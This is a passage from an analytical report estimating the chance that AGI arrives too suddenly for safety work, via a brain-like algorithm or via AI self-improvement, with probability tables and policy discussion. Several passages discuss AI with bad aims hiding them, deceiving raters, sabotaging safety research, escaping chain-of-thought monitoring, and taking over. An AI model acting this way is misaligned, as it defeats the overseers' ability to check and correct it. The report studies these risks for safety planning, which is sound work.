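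Patel responds to the objection that progress depends on new data by arguing that the main gains in training text came from better filtering and from text written by AI. AI researchers do that work without help from experts in other fields. But his evidence covers only the first stage of training. For reinforcement learning, invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that pays specialists to design realistic tasks, such as a company takeover with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. AI agents now help build these tasks, but as long as the work also requires human specialists, automated AI researchers can't improve every skill at machine speed. Patel's argument is strongest for mathematics, programming and AI research.

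Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could end without producing AGI, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks where nobody can write a clear rule for grading the answers.

Informed people still disagree about the timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, the middle of the 2030 to 2050 period in which Byrnes guessed the new kind of AI would appear. If Patel or Kokotajlo is right, self-improvement will very probably come first. If Erdil is right, the new algorithm has a real chance of arriving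 before self-improvement does.

### Safety work at human pace

If AGI comes from AI speeding up AI research, AI that can help with that research must come first. Progress could still be too fast for safety work that depends on people to keep up.

Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work, so they see less of it directly.

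AI can speed up some safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude an open-ended safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the copies closed 97% of a gap in performance, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

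That problem had a score, so the agents could tell when they were improving. Patel thinks AI research is easy to automate because it has such measures. Much of safety research has none, including for some of its most important questions. Developers can test a model's predictions on unseen text, but they have no equivalent test of how a superhuman system will behave once people can no longer check its work.

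By a rough calculation, if AI progress becomes three times as fast, safety researchers can keep up only if AI does at least two-thirds of their work. If progress becomes ten times as fast, that share rises to nine-tenths. The remaining tenth would be deciding whether to trust the results, and people would have about five weeks for decisions that used to take a year.

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, which includes careful discussion inside companies as well as technical research. An AI with bad aims could also corrupt every successor it helps to build. Larger jumps between successive models would give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

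Hardly any data exist on whether safety work is keeping up with AI's capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that the existing evidence, mostly benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether people can still oversee the research. They propose measures for both.

The 60% figure applies only if the company never pauses. Forecasts of the fastest takeoffs assume that nobody stops to check safety, so the speed depends partly on what the developer decides. A company that waited for its safety researchers would progress more slowly, though it might fall behind a rival that didn't wait.

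### If today's AI finds the new algorithm

The two routes could also meet. Automated researchers working for a language model company might discover the brain-like algorithm themselves.

Byrnes's own estimates make this fairly plausible. If a training run needs only ten H100s for two weeks, OpenAI's AI systems could test 1,700 ideas at a time, or about 44,000 a year, on 1% of the chips the company had at the end of 2025. The less compute it takes to test the right algorithm, the more likely a company with many chips and automated researchers is to find it before a small team does.

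The systems would still have to recognise a promising failure, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't help them do that. Some of the measures on Patel's list would be more useful. For example, a system that learned a new video game from very little practice would stand out even if it couldn't write a sentence.

Byrnes's first answer to this mixed case is that language models would help only in the way earlier research software did. That has become harder to defend. The Next Web reports that Anthropic tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step in an existing project differs from inventing a new kind of learning, so Byrnes's answer may still be right.

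His second answer was that the danger would be the same either way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the new AI to gain an overwhelming advantage, and that advantage indeed doesn't depend on who had the idea.

But a large company that discovered the new algorithm would be better prepared than Byrnes's fifteen people. It would have many capable AI researchers it could move to safety work on the algorithm straight away, and probably records of how they had found it. It would also have enough chips to run huge numbers of copies at once, so it could make a mistake on a much larger scale.

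Under this report's definitions, a discovery by automated researchers counts as a sudden arrival only if the progress that follows is too fast for safety work, which it might well be. Davidson and Houlden think that progress won't become 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI, and their simulations don't include such an approach. If automated researchers found one, the self-improvement route could be much more abrupt than one would expect from the 60% and 20% figures.

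## Putting the estimates together

Forecasters have published many probabilities about advanced AI, but almost none for a sudden arrival of the first AGI. Most concern when AGI will arrive or how soon superintelligence will follow. Anyone estimating the chance of a sudden arrival has to combine estimates for separate steps, and the published figures help with only some of them.

### What the published forecasts measure

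The largest survey to cover the speed of takeoff is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered. In one question, they assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

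The 10% is the chance of rapid progress in the two years after machines first outperform people at everything, so it doesn't measure how suddenly they reach that level. Suppose a small team took a new algorithm from its first promising result to that level in a month, and progress then stalled. The transition would count as slow, even though nobody would have had time to make the system safe. It would count as fast if language models reached the same level after twenty years of careful safety work and then improved quickly.

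The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but full automation of all occupations didn't become that likely until 2116. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

Another group of 299 researchers judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was probably right, 47% thought it was probably wrong, and the rest gave it roughly even odds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reported that opinion was still divided among the 25 leading researchers interviewed.

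The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century. AGI could arrive in 2050 either gradually or overnight, so this forecast doesn't indicate how sudden the arrival would be.

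*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier round of forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed to investigate whether AI could cause an explosion in its own abilities. But the questions were about test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached it by the time the institute published the results. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's other forecasts are also too slow, though it doesn't bear directly on whether there will be sudden jumps.

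The institute also reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panel had estimated what percentage of its own members would choose "rapid" as the best description. If every member were certain that exactly 23% would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody expected most of the panel to choose it. The institute later corrected its wording.

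Forecasting platforms mostly give dates too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. It also warns that extending a trend can't predict a break in it. An exception is the Metaculus question based on Christiano's test of world output. Forecasters there put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57%, which leaves at most 43% for a fast one. But a fast takeoff by that test could come from any kind of AI, with or without good safety work.

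The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts of takeoff speed. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow within a year of AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a 60% chance within three years. He raised both figures from the 26% and 43% that the group's simulations produced, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the rest of the economy.

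These estimates change quickly. In the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. It also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

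Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. This forecast is about today's kind of AI, so it doesn't support the idea of an unknown algorithm.

The closest published figures for the new-algorithm route come from two LessWrong users. One, who wrote the BetaStar story, gave a scenario like it more than a 5% chance. The other, in the discussion of Sempere's table, put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level well below 5%. Neither showed how they reached their number.

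### Three steps for the new-algorithm route

Splitting the question into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what, and rarely over current facts. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

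For the new-algorithm route, the calculation is:

chance of a sudden arrival = A × B × C

- A is the chance that the first AGI uses a new learning algorithm that people found and developed with little help from AI.
- B is the chance that, if so, less than a year passes between the algorithm's first clear promise and AGI.
- C is the chance that, if both of those happen, existing AI has done little to make the new system safe.

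The inputs below are illustrations, and none of them comes from a survey.

| View | A: new algorithm | B: under a year | C: little help with safety | Sudden arrival by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 15% | 10% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 60% | 6% |
| Close to Byrnes | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

A is about which route gets to AGI first. As a simple model, suppose each route has a constant chance per year of producing AGI. If the self-improvement route on its own would have a median wait of s years, and the new-algorithm route a median wait of n years, then:

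A = s / (s + n)

The midpoint of Byrnes's 2025 guess of 5 to 25 years is 2040, so n is about 14 years. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. If AGI followed immediately, s would be 2 years and A would be 13%. With Erdil's median of 2040, A would be 50%. If s is 6 years, A is 30%, as in the middle row.

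This model is crude, since automating AI research isn't the same as reaching AGI and the yearly chances are unlikely to stay constant. But it shows why A varies so much. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever reach AGI, which makes s infinite and A close to 100%. Someone who doubts that a better algorithm exists would make n very large.

B depends on how useful half-finished versions of the algorithm would be. Byrnes allows up to two years between the first impressive result and superintelligence. AGI would come somewhat before superintelligence, so 80% for less than a year is a confident reading of his view. Using 50% instead would lower the result in the bottom row from 65% to 41%. The sceptical 10% fits Christiano's older argument that companies would already be selling worse versions. The middle figure of 35% gives weight to Byrnes's reasons, but also to the fact that billion-dollar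 start-ups can try a half-working method at scale.

The AI of 2026 makes the most difference to C. Even in a few months, AI research assistants could test a new system thousands of times and look for faults in its design. But the developers would have to let them, and a small, secretive team might not have enough chips or staff for this. The assistants' experience with language models might also be of limited use on a system that learns differently.

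Kokotajlo doubts that a few months of safety work would be enough, because a capable system with bad aims could hide them until it no longer needed to. That doubt is about whether safety work succeeds, whereas C covers only how much existing AI contributes. If AI assistants do most of the safety work and it fails, the outcome could be catastrophic without counting as a sudden arrival by this definition. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need to estimate at least the chance that safety work fails.

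### Adding the self-improvement route

If the first AGI doesn't come from an algorithm that people found largely by themselves, it could still arrive too fast for safety work. That chance is:

(1 − A) × F × S

F is the chance that AI research by AI sets off a very fast feedback loop, and S is the chance that safety work then falls behind. Using the middle value of 70% for A, 60% for F and 50% for S gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 21%.

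The 60% used for F differs from the 60% in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which applies only if a company automates all of its AI research and never pauses. F has to account for the chance that developers pause or that governments make them. F also depends on what "very fast" means. Lifland's 60% was for superintelligence within three years of an automated coder, and using his 30% for one year instead would halve the result to about 10%.

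Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give some support to a high value of F. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to software research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent this, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it down. They don't give a probability.

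S differs from one danger to another. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up both attack and defence in computer security, so defenders may keep up. Vaccines are harder to speed up than viruses, because people have to manufacture them and give them to each patient. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't work out how to give AI good aims even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. S therefore depends largely on whether developers have trustworthy AI researchers before the fastest progress begins, and on whether they use them for safety.

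The forecaster can add the results for the two routes because no future belongs to both. Imagine 100 futures that match the middle inputs:

- In 30 of them, people find the new algorithm largely without AI. It produces AGI within a year in about 10 of these, and existing AI does little for safety in about 6 of those 10.
- In the other 70, the first AGI comes some other way. A very fast feedback loop follows in 42 of these, and safety work falls behind in 21 of those 42.

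Altogether, AGI arrives suddenly in about 27 of the 100 futures. The group of 70 includes any future in which automated researchers discover the new algorithm.

A sceptic about brain-like AGI gets nearly the same total. With A at 15%, and F and S unchanged, the self-improvement route contributes 25.5%, and the sceptic's 0.8% for the new algorithm brings the total to 26%. People who find Byrnes's scenario far-fetched can therefore still have good reason to expect a sudden arrival, unless they also doubt the feedback loop or expect safety work to keep up. With inputs close to Byrnes's, the total is 68%, nearly all of it from the new algorithm.

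### Which input matters most

For the new-algorithm route, the inputs close to Byrnes's give a result 86 times as high as the sceptical inputs do. A contributes a factor of 6, B a factor of 8 and C a factor of 1.8. The next table starts from the middle inputs and changes one at a time.

| Input changed | Range tried | New-algorithm route | Both routes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new algorithm comes first | 15% to 90% | 3% to 19% | 29% to 22% |
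| B: under a year to AGI | 10% to 80% | 2% to 14% | 23% to 35% |
| C: little help with safety | 50% to 90% | 5% to 9% | 26% to 30% |
| F: very fast feedback loop | 30% to 80% | 6% throughout | 17% to 34% |
| S: safety work falls behind | 20% to 80% | 6% throughout | 15% to 40% |

A and B matter most for the new-algorithm route alone, but S matters most for both routes together. Raising A lowers the combined total slightly because, with the middle inputs, a sudden arrival is more likely if today's kind of AI reaches AGI first (30%) than if a new algorithm does (21%). The ranges are partly subjective, but S would still have the largest effect if every input rose by the same number of percentage points.

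Different evidence would change each input. A would rise if a system learned unfamiliar games from very little practice, using a method unlike a language model's, and fall if AI research were rapidly automated. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters reconsider longer timelines if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's measure, the share was 26% in August 2026.

The most useful evidence about B would be the commercial record of new learning methods. If one of them became clearly promising and then spent two years as a mediocre product, B should fall sharply. It should rise sharply if a method went from toy problems to matching language models within a few months.

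Companies already have much of the data that would help estimate F. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r and of how much a shortage of experiments slows progress. To improve the estimates of C and S, developers would need to measure how much AI speeds up safety research compared with the rest of AI research. If the speed-up is about equal, including for work that has no automatic score, S should be much lower than 50%.

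### Common mistakes

People often switch between the two routes without noticing, and so may mistake evidence for a sudden arrival in general for support for Byrnes. For example, if news that AI is doing more of Anthropic's research lowers A from 30% to 15%, the total rises from 27% to 29%, but the new-algorithm result falls from 6% to 3%. Someone who then quotes the 29% total as the chance of a brain-like AGI appearing from nowhere overstates that chance nearly tenfold.

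Estimating the steps separately and multiplying them as if they were unrelated is also a mistake. Suppose a new algorithm is equally likely to come from a secretive small team or a large company. The team has a 60% chance of reaching AGI within a year and a 90% chance of getting little safety help from existing AI. For the company, the chances are 10% and 30%. The averages are 35% and 60%, as in the middle row, and their product is 21%. But most of the fast cases come from the team, which is also more likely to get little help. Multiplying within each case first gives 54% and 3%, which average 28.5%. The correct value of C, given a fast arrival, would be 81% instead of 60%.

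The AI Futures Project found a similar connection in its own model. About 17% of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those in which AI automated coding by 2027. Kokotajlo suspects that a later start could also make takeoff faster, because far more chips would be available.

Another common error is to count one argument twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that intelligence has a simple core. If it does, A is 70% and B is 50%, and if it doesn't, A is 17% and B is 14%. Overall, A comes to about 30%. If the new algorithm wins (A), the chance of a simple core rises from 25% to 58%, and B averages 35%. That 35% already includes the possibility of a simple core, so raising B to 50% "because intelligence might have a simple core" would count the same argument again and turn the 6% into 9%.

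Forecasters can make the same error with other people's forecasts. Mowshowitz describes both the AI Futures Project's new dates and Christiano's new predictions as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts based on separate data.

Finally, people sometimes use a base rate as if it were a forecast. Sempere's 8% is the chance of a large jump somewhere in AI within 15 years, whether or not it produces AGI, and it is close to the middle estimate of 6% only by coincidence. The estimate that large jumps account for 4% to 5% of progress in ordinary technologies is a better starting point for B. A forecaster should go above that only for reasons specific to AI, such as the brain's efficient learning, and should be able to say how much each reason adds.

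## What earlier safety research and rules would lose

With the middle inputs, the chance that AGI arrives suddenly is about 27%. Safety researchers who take that estimate seriously have to ask how much of their present work would still be useful if that happened.

A sudden arrival could make earlier safety research and rules obsolete by producing a different kind of system from the one they were based on. It could also take away time that researchers were counting on. Developers generally expect each generation of AI to help check the next. A company that plans on three years of such help before superintelligence might get only three months.

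The new-algorithm route could do both kinds of damage. On the self-improvement route, most of the damage would come from lost time. The first AGI there would probably still be a language model or something close to one, so existing methods would apply to it at the start.

### What each kind of work assumes

| Kind of work | What it assumes | Brain-like AGI | Self-improvement route |
|---|---|---|---|
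| Interpreting a language model's internals | The network stays the same long enough to map | Some techniques carry over, but the maps don't | Holds, but every new model needs a new map |
| Reading its written reasoning | The system does its important thinking in words | Probably fails | Holds unless developers switch to reasoning without words |
| Training on human text and feedback | The system starts by imitating people | Mostly fails | Holds, but less as reinforcement learning grows |
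| Testing before release | Abilities stay much the same after the test, and there is a release | Probably fails on both counts | Holds, with less time for each test |
| Theory of goal-directed agents | The system chooses actions to reach goals | Holds | Holds in part |
| Study of human social instincts | Developers can give the system rewards like the brain's | Holds if the system is close enough to a brain | Mostly fails |

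Researchers interpret language models by looking for patterns in their internal numbers that correspond to concepts, such as a person's name or an intention to deceive. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so a map of these patterns remains correct while the model is in use. Researchers would have to map a brain-like AGI from scratch because it would be unfamiliar, and keep updating the map because its weights would change as it learned. Some general techniques would probably still work, such as training a small extra network to detect a concept. On the self-improvement route, researchers might face a new model every few weeks, though AI could do much of the remapping.

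Developers can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of cheating. A brain-like AGI might talk to itself as people do, but it would choose actions by searching its own model of the world, and people's inner speech captures only part of how they decide. Developers could also lose the written steps on the self-improvement route, if automated researchers found that models reason better in streams of numbers than in sentences.

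Language models first learn human habits from human text. Developers then adjust the models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. By Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI wouldn't learn by imitation, so it would begin without those habits. It would treat good ratings as one more reward to pursue, whether by doing good work or by fooling the raters. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that such systems will be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models. If programmers mixed imitation into a brain-like system, as the commenter thought they could, part of what developers have learned about training on text would carry over.

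Tests before release are useful if a system can do roughly the same things in use as in the test. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might not understand something when people test it, and then figure it out later. He also expects developers to reach superintelligence before they release anything, in which case a rule requiring tests before release would apply too late. On the self-improvement route, companies can still test each model, but they put it to work on AI research before releasing it.

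The theory of goal-directed agents covers any system that chooses actions to reach goals, however it is built. It includes the well-known argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stop people from switching it off. The theory suits systems built on reinforcement learning and planning, but it suits language models less well because they get most of their ability from imitation.

Byrnes's own research is on the brain, including the innate drives that lead people to care what others feel and think. If researchers understood those drives, they might be able to build something similar into a brain-like AGI. Brains already exist, so people can study them long before anyone has built the AI. But most of the details will be useless if the new algorithm turns out to be unlike a brain, or if language models become AGI first.

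### A target that has already moved

The kind of AI that safety theory addresses has changed before. In the 2000s, many of the people who worried about AI imagined a small group building a machine that would pursue its stated goal literally, with no common sense. Then a large industry built language models, which mostly understand what people mean.

Byrnes complains that safety researchers now laugh at both of the old ideas, which he still believes. He estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, and scrolled through 20 posts before finding one that didn't depend on this assumption.

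The early theorists chose a kind of system to study years before anyone could build it, and language models made parts of their work look dated. If Byrnes is right, those parts will become relevant again. People who study only language models are also betting on one kind of system, but they can run experiments on it.

### Byrnes's case for starting now

Byrnes concludes that people need to work out how to make brain-like AGI safe, and how to test it in isolation, while the method is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or ideally earlier. He expects superintelligence to arrive within two years of the method first looking relevant to AGI.

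He doesn't think the new kind of AI could rescue people who started late. They would want its help with alignment research, which tries to give AI aims that people would endorse, but they couldn't trust that help unless the research had already been done. An AI that doesn't care about solving the problem would at best try to impress the people judging its answers, and wrong ideas about alignment have often impressed people. At worst, it would deliberately deceive them.

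Even a trustworthy system would probably become able to help with alignment research too late. Byrnes argues that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to this research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, because it would only need to put together a few more pieces of a method that already nearly worked. Alignment research is harder because it requires anticipating new problems and finding new concepts for them.

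This argument depends on his belief that intelligence has a simple core. If the last part of the path took thousands of separate improvements, a system that was already good at research could spend years on safety before anyone finished them.

### Help from the AI that already exists

Joe Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, is more hopeful. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up making AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up making the next AI safe. If AI speeds up only the first kind of work, developers will probably soon have systems they can't control, unless they hold back for a long time. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be very foolish to give up on using AI labour for safety before seriously trying it.

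He hopes for a "sweet spot", a level of ability at which AI can greatly improve safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. He suggests that if developers are willing to pause only briefly, this could be the best time, because AI could do safety research during the pause. He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that it would last long enough for developers to benefit. He also worries that people won't be able to judge the AI's safety work, that an AI with bad aims will sabotage that work in particular, and that AI will learn to do capabilities research much earlier than safety research.

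In these terms, Byrnes believes that brain-like AGI has no sweet spot. Figures from the commenter who disputed the AlphaZero comparison suggest it might have one. The commenter estimates from Go programs that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman level would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. If a team reached the lower level with ten H100s in two weeks, it would need 300 to 3,000 of them to reach the higher one in the same time. At $2.60 per chip-hour, that would cost between $260,000 and $2.6 million. A small team could probably find the money, but it would have to decide to do the larger run, and it could first use its human-level system to work on safety. Byrnes would reply that the team could get the same gain from obvious improvements to the algorithm, without renting more chips.

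A better answer to Byrnes is that language models could provide the help before anyone finds the new algorithm. His argument about the order in which abilities arrive applies only to the new kind of AI. He welcomes help from language models, but expects them to help no more than earlier research software did.

That expectation has not held up well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed three days later. Carlsmith granted in a comment that his analysis might not hold if current methods turned out to be broadly unable to automate sophisticated intellectual work. Such a limitation looks much less likely after the 2026 proofs.

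A theorist could use these abilities now, for example by describing a simple brain-like learner mathematically, with a world model, a planner and a reward, and then asking an AI which rewards would lead the learner to deceive its trainers. The AI could look for proofs and counterexamples, and test them on toy models. For now a person would probably have to supply the definitions, which may be the hardest part. Nobody has a formula for caring about people, and a correct proof about the wrong formula would be useless. Byrnes is right that safety research needs new concepts, and the mathematical results are weaker evidence that AI can develop them, because most of those results settled questions that people had already stated.

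Work done in advance would also change the forecast, because the previous section's calculation included C, the chance that existing AI has done little to make the new system safe. If language models identify dangerous designs beforehand and developers use the results, C falls. A sudden arrival in that sense becomes less likely, even if the discovery itself is just as abrupt.

Carlsmith also describes the much more pessimistic view, held by MIRI's leaders as of early 2024, that people should not attempt alignment until they have found ways to make themselves more intelligent. That would probably require a long pause in AI development. A brain-like AGI within the next decade would leave little time for such a pause, and a small team could ignore it.

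### Working early on a blurred target

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argues that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. For these reasons Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

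Other work, such as recruiting people who will recruit others or finding out which direction to take, is worth more if people do it early. Ord thought that an hour of such work could be worth ten times as much as an ordinary hour. Some research is also worth doing early because it shows whether a danger is real or persuades other academics to take the subject seriously.

Some research can't be hurried later, since a theory may need its discoveries in a certain order. Suppose a theory of safe rewards takes six discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and needs six months however many people help. The theory would take three years, longer than the two years Byrnes allows after the first impressive result. Ord was least certain about this effect, though, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. AI that finds proofs quickly could also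 shorten each step.

When Ord was writing, experts in surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Most of the danger seemed to be 25 to 35 years away, so it made sense to wait for a clearer view. Researchers now have a fairly clear view of language models, because they can study the systems that worry them. They may not get a clear view of a brain-like algorithm until there are two years left or less. People therefore can't safely postpone safety work on such an algorithm, even though that work is the most likely to miss its target.

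Part of the solution is to prepare things that would be useful with any algorithm. For example, safety researchers could practise on unfamiliar learning systems, and a charity could keep money ready for emergency work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue more broadly for preparing now. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They also think people can't leave every resulting problem to future AI, because some will arrive before AI can help and some opportunities to deal with them will close early.

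### How to divide the researchers

A simple calculation shows how likely a new algorithm has to be before theory is the better choice. Suppose that a year of work on language models is worth 1 if the first AGI is a language model and 0.1 if it isn't. A year of theory is worth 0.3 in both cases. If q is the chance that the first AGI uses a new algorithm, the expected values are:

language-model work = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9q

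theory = 0.3

The two are equal when q = 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Theory is the better choice only above that.

The previous section's A is too low to use for q because it leaves out algorithms that automated researchers discover, which would make work on language models obsolete just as surely. If people find the new algorithm in 30 of 100 futures and automated researchers find it in another 20, q is 50%. Work on language models is then worth 0.55, nearly twice as much as theory. If q is 90%, close to Byrnes's view, that work is worth only 0.19.

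The result depends heavily on the invented values. If theory were worth 0.5, it would be the better choice whenever the chance of a new algorithm was above 56%. If instead work on language models kept 0.3 of its value with a new algorithm, theory would never do better. Researchers can therefore improve these estimates by testing their methods on very different kinds of AI, such as game-playing systems that learn entirely from experience. A method that still works there deserves a value higher than 0.1.

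The calculation seems to imply that everyone should do the same kind of work, but that would be right only if the hundredth researcher on a problem added as much as the first. Usually the first few people make the easiest discoveries. As an illustration, suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. With 100 researchers and q at 30%, the hundredth person working on language models adds about 0.04, while the first theorist adds 0.3. The best division of the 100 depends on q as follows:

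| Chance that the first AGI uses a new algorithm | Language-model researchers | Theorists |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 89 | 11 |
| 30% | 86 | 14 |
| 50% | 77 | 23 |
| 78% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 29 | 71 |

By this calculation, even someone who gives a new algorithm only a 15% chance should want 11 theorists, and someone close to Byrnes's view should still want 29 people on language models. If his figure of 95% is roughly right, fewer than 5 people in 100 now work on anything other than language models. That is too few for almost any probability of a new algorithm, although a different assumption about diminishing returns would change the numbers.

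### Limits on training compute

Rules have the same problem as research, because lawmakers have written them for existing AI. Many apply only to developers that use a lot of computing power. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

A recent Californian bill, SB 27, uses the same number. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would limit the share of a company's computing power that can go into that work. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to automate it.

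Byrnes's team would be far below both limits. Ten H100s at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Even if each of its fifteen people cost $1 million a year, the team would spend less than 2% of the billion-dollar limit. The start-ups that raised about a billion dollars each in 2026 to try other methods would probably stay below the limits too, unless they spent nearly all of it within a year.

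The compute limit might apply if a brain-like algorithm needed much more computation than Byrnes thinks. Thirty years of learning at Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. At his high estimate it takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit. A team using that many chips would also be much easier to find.

Compute is becoming a worse measure for language models too. When Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried about what this meant for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another user replied that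 Anthropic's strongest models might have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Limiting pretraining loss instead of compute would avoid this problem, but Kaplan says that loss limits have their own drawbacks.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

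Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company's safety and security researchers can use a new model during those two weeks, while people working on capabilities can't. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

On the self-improvement route, this gives safety work a head start with each new model, though the delay itself would be fairly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

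In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that a year or two would be too little time, because making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

If the first AGI came from a new algorithm, the waiting period would do very little. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the team in Byrnes's scenario would be unknown. Even if the law covered the team, its members could keep improving the system themselves during the wait, and Byrnes doesn't think they would need the system's help to reach superintelligence.

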